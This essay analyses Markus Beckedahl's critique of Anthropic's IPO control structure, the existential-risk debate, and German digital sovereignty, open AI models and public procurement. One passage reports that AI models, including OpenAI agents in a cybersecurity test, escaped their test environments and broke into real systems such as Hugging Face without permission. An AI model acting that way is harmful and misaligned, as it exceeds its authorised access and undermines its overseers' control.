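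Beckedahl's broader objection still holds after the correction. If seven founders and four trustees hold the power, the public elected none of those eleven people. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not help much, because it would hand the decisions to investors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quicker profits. But Beckedahl calls Anthropic's choices political decisions that concern everyone, and says nobody should have to trust seven people to make them well.

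He also wrote that the seven consider themselves the only people able to handle AI responsibly. The prospectus is slightly more modest. It calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which doesn't mean that nobody else is fit. The founders also let outsiders pick most of the board, which they would hardly have done if they trusted only themselves.

### What he says about existential risk

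Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. In the Anthropic article, Beckedahl reports that the founders think AI is extremely dangerous and conclude that they must win the race to "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't deny the risk, but he rejects their conclusion because it gives a few people too much power. His quotation marks around "superintelligence" suggest some distance from the idea, but he doesn't argue that such systems are impossible or harmless, or estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

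Beckedahl also doesn't clearly rank existential risk below present harms. He expects the new philanthropy to draw attention away from questions that are "also important", such as who pays for damage caused by AI and how people can get systems they can trust. The word "also" suggests that he considers existential risk important too. Kanowski goes further in a quotation at the top of his own article, saying that people talk too much about the dangers of AI and too little about the danger of letting a few firms decide the future. Beckedahl linked to that article, but this doesn't show that he agrees with all of it.

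In these texts, therefore, he mostly objects to who makes the decisions, and he is also suspicious about who sets the agenda. He may have said more elsewhere. The obvious occasions were two appeals in 2023, which Goudarzi (2023) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI companies to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In May, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No comment by Beckedahl on either appeal has turned up.

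The *Blätter* essay is clearer about the disasters he has in mind. He wrote that people must stop treating dystopias as hypothetical, and gave the examples of an authoritarian government taking over existing databases and a president cutting off a newsroom. In both, the danger comes from people using technology against other people. He reasons from worst cases without first showing that they are likely, as do people who worry about losing control of AI, so it would be inconsistent of him to dismiss their scenario merely because it is speculative.

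### Motives and evidence

Beckedahl tells readers not to be taken in by Anthropic's "responsible PR rhetoric". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. A company can make such an offer without giving anything up, because its competitors are unlikely to accept.

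A motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false, though. A fire-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The test is whether the warning has support from people and events that don't depend on the companies' word.

Some of the warnings come from researchers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who have products to sell, signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, who had left Google shortly before. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him as saying that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His resignation did not help Anthropic's image, and it came two months before the company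 sold shares. None of these people can prove that a catastrophe is coming, but their concern is hard to explain as marketing.

Anthropic's statements about safety can also harm the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the prospectus lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" as possible results of its position on safety. In the same document, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither passage is strong evidence of what the founders believe, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves if investors sue.

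The break-ins of summer 2026 are better evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The news raised fears that models could act outside human control and do more serious harm.

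These incidents fall far short of human extinction. They happened during tests, and nobody has shown that the models were trying to gain lasting power. But the models reached places their makers thought they could not reach, and did things there that their makers had not intended. Anyone who regards the loss of human control as a story invented for investors has to explain these incidents.

They also strengthen Beckedahl's case, although he doesn't mention them in the Anthropic article. The companies designed the tests, and their own precautions failed to contain the models. Afterwards, according to Fortune, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, so they again decided for themselves how much caution was enough. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place.

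### Why Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous

Anthropic has long argued that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, so it is better for developers who take the danger seriously to be among the leaders than to leave the field to others. In its view, these developers can study the most advanced models directly, show that safety measures work and influence the rules. The company's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, described the company's approach as making useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

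Amodei has also tried to separate his warnings from alarmism. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. They used language like that of religion or science fiction, he wrote, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Joining the AI race because others are already in it is a weak justification, since each company that joins gives the others another reason to race. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* identifies a second problem, in Amodei's plan to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones once there is more evidence. He expects powerful AI within a year or two, and legislatures rarely work that fast.

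Beckedahl's objection to private control holds whether or not the founders are right about the danger of AI, so he can leave open how dangerous it is. If AI is as dangerous as they believe, it matters even more that seven people should not decide about it on everybody's behalf. If they are exaggerating, they lose their main justification for building it themselves and keeping control.

### The MisAnthropic statement

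On 18 November 2026, the day before Beckedahl's article appeared, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to be the first to build it. It also says the company uses its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it. It ends by rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

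Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the following evening. The signatories disagree about a great deal. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the founders of the campaign PauseAI fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon also signed. Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, is a leading figure of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Beckedahl's name is not on the list published on the statement's website.

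Beckedahl and the signatories agree that Anthropic's talk of responsibility helps it gain power. The signatories' main charge is that Anthropic is unsafe and doesn't live up to its own warnings, so the company could answer much of their criticism by keeping stricter promises or leaving the race. Beckedahl's main objection is that people depend on the good judgement of a few founders, and he would object to this even if Anthropic were perfectly careful.

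The statement also shows that fear of AI and distrust of AI companies often go together. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 one-sentence warning about extinction, signed the statement and attacked Anthropic's "safety" branding in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, accuses OpenAI in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* of supporting regulation before one audience and opposing it before another. Beckedahl could therefore find allies among people who worry mainly about extinction, a risk he rarely discusses.

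They would probably disagree about what to do next. Beckedahl wants competition among many AI models, so that no company can make its customers dependent. But if advanced models can escape their makers' control, having more companies build them creates more chances for that to happen and puts more pressure on each company to skip precautions. To weigh this risk against the danger of dependence, he would have to say how serious he thinks it is.

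## Digital sovereignty and alternatives to Big Tech AI

Beckedahl advocates digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or society to choose, run and replace its digital technology without depending on one supplier or foreign government. He does not want Germany to build everything itself. In October 2026 he and his colleague Kanowski wrote that Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips, was welcome to invest in Germany and sell its hardware there, but complained that the government was doing too little to create other options.

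### The investment summit

In *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), Beckedahl and Kanowski examined the "Invest in Germany" summit of 20 October. Bergt (2026) recalled in *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels* that a year before the summit, the German and French governments had promised a new level of effort to become less dependent on American technology companies and an erratic American president. Beckedahl and Kanowski wrote that either nothing or the opposite had happened since.

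At the summit, Amazon announced that it would invest 16 billion euros in Germany in 2027. The two asked how much of this was new, because the figure matched the trend of Amazon's earlier spending. They offered no breakdown, so this is only a suspicion, and even previously planned spending can pay for new data centres. Their stronger objection is that the investment extends Amazon's lead in online retail and cloud computing, however much of it is new.

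The federal government also agreed on a 300-million-euro cooperation with Nvidia, though the details were still unclear. Officials spoke of letting companies train industrial AI on their own data. The news programme Tagesschau suggested that the state might subsidise companies that rent computing power from Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom. If so, some of the public money would go to the supplier Germany already depends on.

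On stage, Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "How should we regulate AI?" Beckedahl and Kanowski took this as a sign that the government had little ambition. Governments routinely consult the companies they regulate, so Merz's question matters less than who else the government listens to. Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain, who also write for the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, wrote in its *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) that critical voices were almost absent from the government's digital summit two weeks later.

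### American data centres and the Cloud Act

On 29 October Beckedahl attacked the thinking he saw behind such deals. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), he described it as a belief that nothing will happen to Germany if American companies build enough data centres there, because the two countries will be too closely tied. He compared this to buying another carton of cigarettes to quit smoking.

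A company with billions invested in German buildings may still have to comply if Washington orders it to cut off its German customers, even though it would lose a lot and would lobby against the order. Anthropic had an interest in selling its models Mythos and Fable, but in June 2026, as Beckedahl noted, US export controls suddenly made them unavailable until the end of the month.

Storing data in Germany doesn't put it beyond American reach either. *Toxic Tech Dependency*, by the technology vendor ayedo, explains that the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. The authorities need a warrant or a similar order, and the company can challenge it in court. In his *Blätter* essay, Beckedahl wrote that the Act obliges these companies and their foreign subsidiaries to work with US intelligence services. That is imprecise, because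 the Act mainly concerns criminal investigations, and the intelligence services rely on a separate surveillance law. The practical problem for a German authority is much the same under either law. Encryption protects stored files if only the customer has the key, but an AI model normally has to process text in readable form.

Washington would need sanctions or export controls to switch off a service, since the Cloud Act gives nobody that power. A supplier could also stop sending updates. Beckedahl's example is a plan for Germany's foreign, domestic and military intelligence services to share secrets through Google's cloud software. The services are supposed to control the system themselves, but he argued that they could still be blackmailed through updates. The threat would work even if Google never saw a file, because software gets riskier to run with each month it goes without security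 fixes.

### Buying, switching and liability

The state is Germany's largest IT customer, and Beckedahl considers its purchasing power its strongest means of supporting alternatives to Big Tech. If it reliably orders from European and open-source suppliers, they can count on the income and invest in better products. He wrote that the federal government pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licences and spends only in the low tens of millions on alternatives. Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026), in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech*, put the annual licence fees at a billion or more. The two figures may cover different contracts, but spending on alternatives is far below both.

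Some alternatives already exist. *Digital sovereignty with open source software in the public sector* (Neuhaus, 2025) describes ZenDiS, the federal centre for digital sovereignty, which offers authorities an open-source workplace package called openDesk and cooperates with the French and Dutch governments. In Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Transkript systemrelevant 273*, Stefan Lücking complained that ZenDiS was not even in the programme of the 2025 Franco-German summit.

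Beckedahl wants authorities to prefer open AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to run and check them on their own servers. But a rule that covered only new purchases would miss a lot of AI. *Kliniken ohne Kontrolle* (Krempl, 2026) reports on a study of European hospitals by the civil-rights group Liberties, based on tender data and interviews with more than 50 experts. The study found that most AI reached the hospitals through existing contracts and routine software updates, and that the hospitals bought only a fraction of it through open tenders. To have much effect, the preference for open models would also have to apply when authorities renew contracts, and authorities would need a right to turn off AI functions they never ordered.

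Beckedahl also wants changing AI supplier to be as easy as changing mobile phone provider. Mobile customers can leave easily because the law requires the old provider to transfer their number. An AI customer has more to move, including documents, chat histories, standing instructions and links to other software. The law can require suppliers to export all of these in a common format, and the EU's Data Act already obliges cloud providers to help customers leave. Workflows are harder to move because an instruction that works well with one model may work badly with another, so the customer has to test everything again. Beckedahl says people must be able to take their workflows with them but doesn't explain how.

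Beckedahl is vaguer about liability for damage caused by AI. With Kanowski he called for making manufacturers responsible for safety, but he has proposed no detailed rule. New EU product-liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require the victim to prove negligence. They exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside any business activity. An authority that downloads such a model may therefore have nobody to sue if it causes harm, and would itself have to answer to the injured citizen. The open models Beckedahl wants make it harder to hold manufacturers liable, as he also wants, unless the authority buys the model with a support contract from a company that accepts the risk.

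Beckedahl expects a good deal from existing laws if somebody enforces them. In *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*, his essay for the journal *Communicatio Socialis*, he called enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act timid. He saw a structural reason for this in the European Commission's dual role. It both regulates the platforms and negotiates tariffs with the United States, so it might give up democratic principles in exchange for lower duties on cars. On data protection, he blamed Ireland, which supervises many of the companies and earns well from hosting them. He doesn't call for an independent EU enforcement agency in the essay, though it would be an obvious remedy for the Commission's conflict of interest.

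He would also break up Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would stop Amazon from using its shop to support its cloud business, for example, but the cloud business would be as large as before. A German ministry that depended on it would still need an alternative provider.

### Social media and public debate

The same essay applies the idea of easy exit to social media. Beckedahl wants many separate services linked by open protocols such as ActivityPub, which connects Mastodon with other networks. People using different services can then talk to each other, much as they can with e-mail, and can leave one company without losing touch with everyone on it. He doesn't want a European Facebook, and he expects that endless debate would end such a project before anyone had built it.

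Beckedahl would add comments and discussion to the public broadcasters' online media libraries, which are starting to offer user accounts. In *Blätter*, he proposed spending a tenth of the broadcasters' budget on technological independence. That would be about 900 million euros a year, since the licence fee brings in roughly 9 billion. He wants the forums to be independent of the state. Their moderators would still have to decide which political comments to delete, and viewers who already distrust the broadcasters would hardly trust those decisions.

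Money alone would not bring people to the new services. To make X less important, Beckedahl suggests that journalists stop quoting and embedding its posts, and that public bodies be required to keep at least one account on an open network. He also wants platforms to explain how their algorithms select posts and to stop penalising links to other sites.

### A text assistant for a public authority

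Suppose an authority with 1,000 employees wants an assistant that summarises files and drafts letters. Each employee uses it 20 times a day, 220 days a year. Each use takes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and produces 500 of output. The yearly total is 8.8 billion tokens of input and 2.2 billion of output.

The German hosting company Hetzner now rents out open models that run only in its own data centres, and it processes requests only in the EU. *Hetzner startet KI-API mit offenen Modellen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the prices before VAT. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs 0.63 euros per million input tokens and 2.52 euros per million output tokens. At those rates, the authority would pay about 11,100 euros a year. Kolibri 1, a smaller model for conversation and document search from the German developer Aleph Alpha, would cost it about 1,200 euros a year.

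Assuming a closed American assistant cost 20 euros per employee per month, the authority would pay 240,000 euros a year. But that price would normally include a finished program, user accounts and support, while Hetzner sells only access to the model. The authority could spend most of the difference in price on two or three specialists to build and maintain the rest.

An authority that runs the model on its own servers, as Beckedahl recommends, has to buy chips that cost the same whether or not anyone uses them. If its staff work eight hours a day, 220 days a year, the chips would be busy for at most a fifth of the time. Small authorities would do better to share a public data centre. That would still meet his aim, because the state would control the servers.

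The open model would clearly give the authority more control. No American company would hold the authority's text, so investigators could not use the Cloud Act to order one to hand it over. An export ban also could not remove a model already on the authority's servers. But checking the model is harder than Beckedahl suggests. The authority can test how the model answers and monitor where its data goes, but it can't read the parameters like ordinary program code or look up what the developer trained the model on. In *Große KI-Modelle im Datenschutz-Check*, Krempl (2026) reported that none of the companies in a comparison of 13 chatbots, including several that publish open models, disclosed their training data in detail.

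The closed service will probably give better answers to the hardest questions, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. This may not matter for summarising a building application, and the authority can easily check by trying both on a hundred old files. Switching models later is easier with the open model, because the authority can keep the documents and instructions on its own system and replace only the model. The authority will still depend on the specialists who built that system, and could lose them.

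### Chinese models and the risk of misuse

Preferring open models could replace American dependence with Chinese dependence. In *Forscher*, Krempl (2026) described a study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that found Chinese models accounted for 61 percent of German token use on OpenRouter in July and August 2026. A year earlier, their share in Europe had been about 15 percent. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, so the figure is weak evidence about AI use in ministries or in companies that buy directly from OpenAI. Still, the study warned that Western users would suffer if Beijing restricted exports of AI models.

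An authority that had downloaded a Chinese model would suffer less than customers of a closed service, because it could keep using the model and would lose only the later versions. It could then move to a European model if a good enough one existed, which is a reason to buy models such as Kolibri now even if they are weaker. The study also named cybersecurity as a risk. Running a Chinese model in Germany keeps the data there but doesn't guarantee that the model writes secure code.

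Misuse is a bigger gap in Beckedahl's proposal. The developer of a closed model can block a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once somebody has published a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Nobody can recall the copies, which also means a foreign government can't take the model away from a German authority, so Beckedahl can't have that protection without the risk of misuse.

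An authority that installs a model already available to everyone adds almost nothing to the danger. But Beckedahl wants the state to create a market, and reliable public orders would encourage companies to publish more powerful models. He could limit the preference to models that have passed independent tests for dangerous abilities before publication. He doesn't discuss the problem in his articles of October and November 2026.

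### Sovereignty and the picture of a colony

Aline Blankertz also wants democratic control over technology but distrusts the whole project. In *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), she argued that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence. She pointed out that Nvidia and Microsoft use the word "sovereignty" to sell more chips and data centres in Europe.

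Beckedahl makes nearly the same complaint about the German government, so this part of her argument supports him. Her argument is more of a problem for his wish to strengthen European companies, because a European AI supplier can lock in its customers as firmly as an American one and probably trains its models on Nvidia chips. Beckedahl asks for "European and open-source" suppliers but doesn't say which quality matters more when an authority must choose between a closed European model and an open foreign one. His own argument against dependence is a reason to choose the open model, because the authority can run it without its maker.

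Blankertz and her co-author Malte Engeler also go further than Beckedahl, who asks which AI the state should buy. In *Wie geht digitale Solidarität, Aline Blankertz und Malte Engeler?*, Dachwitz (2026) interviewed them about their rejection of AI, their criticism of the digital-rights movement and their wish to bring platforms into common ownership. Their position raises the question of whether the state should buy AI at all.

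Sven Hilbig of the aid organisation Brot für die Welt and the netzpolitik.org journalist Ingo Dachwitz object to politicians who call Europe a digital colony of Big Tech, arguing that Europe itself profits from colonial relations. Its devices need cobalt, three quarters of which comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where mining has involved child labour and forced evictions. Badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines prepare the data for AI models that Europeans use. Renata Ávila Pinto of the Open Knowledge Foundation defends the colonial comparison in Green European Journal's *Digital Colonialism* (2026). She places the divide between the richest one percent and everyone else, not between North and South.

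Beckedahl doesn't use the colony metaphor in either October article, in his article on Anthropic's listing or in his two essays. Hilbig and Dachwitz name other people who do, among them the culture commissioner Wolfram Weimer. They also call Europe's dependence self-inflicted, and Beckedahl and Kanowski agree that Europe made a mistake when it let a few foreign firms dominate its markets. Their objection to the word therefore doesn't apply to him, but their point about who bears the burdens of Europe's technology does. A German server running an open model also contains mined metals, and in these texts Beckedahl asks whom Europe depends on but not who would bear the burdens of the alternatives.
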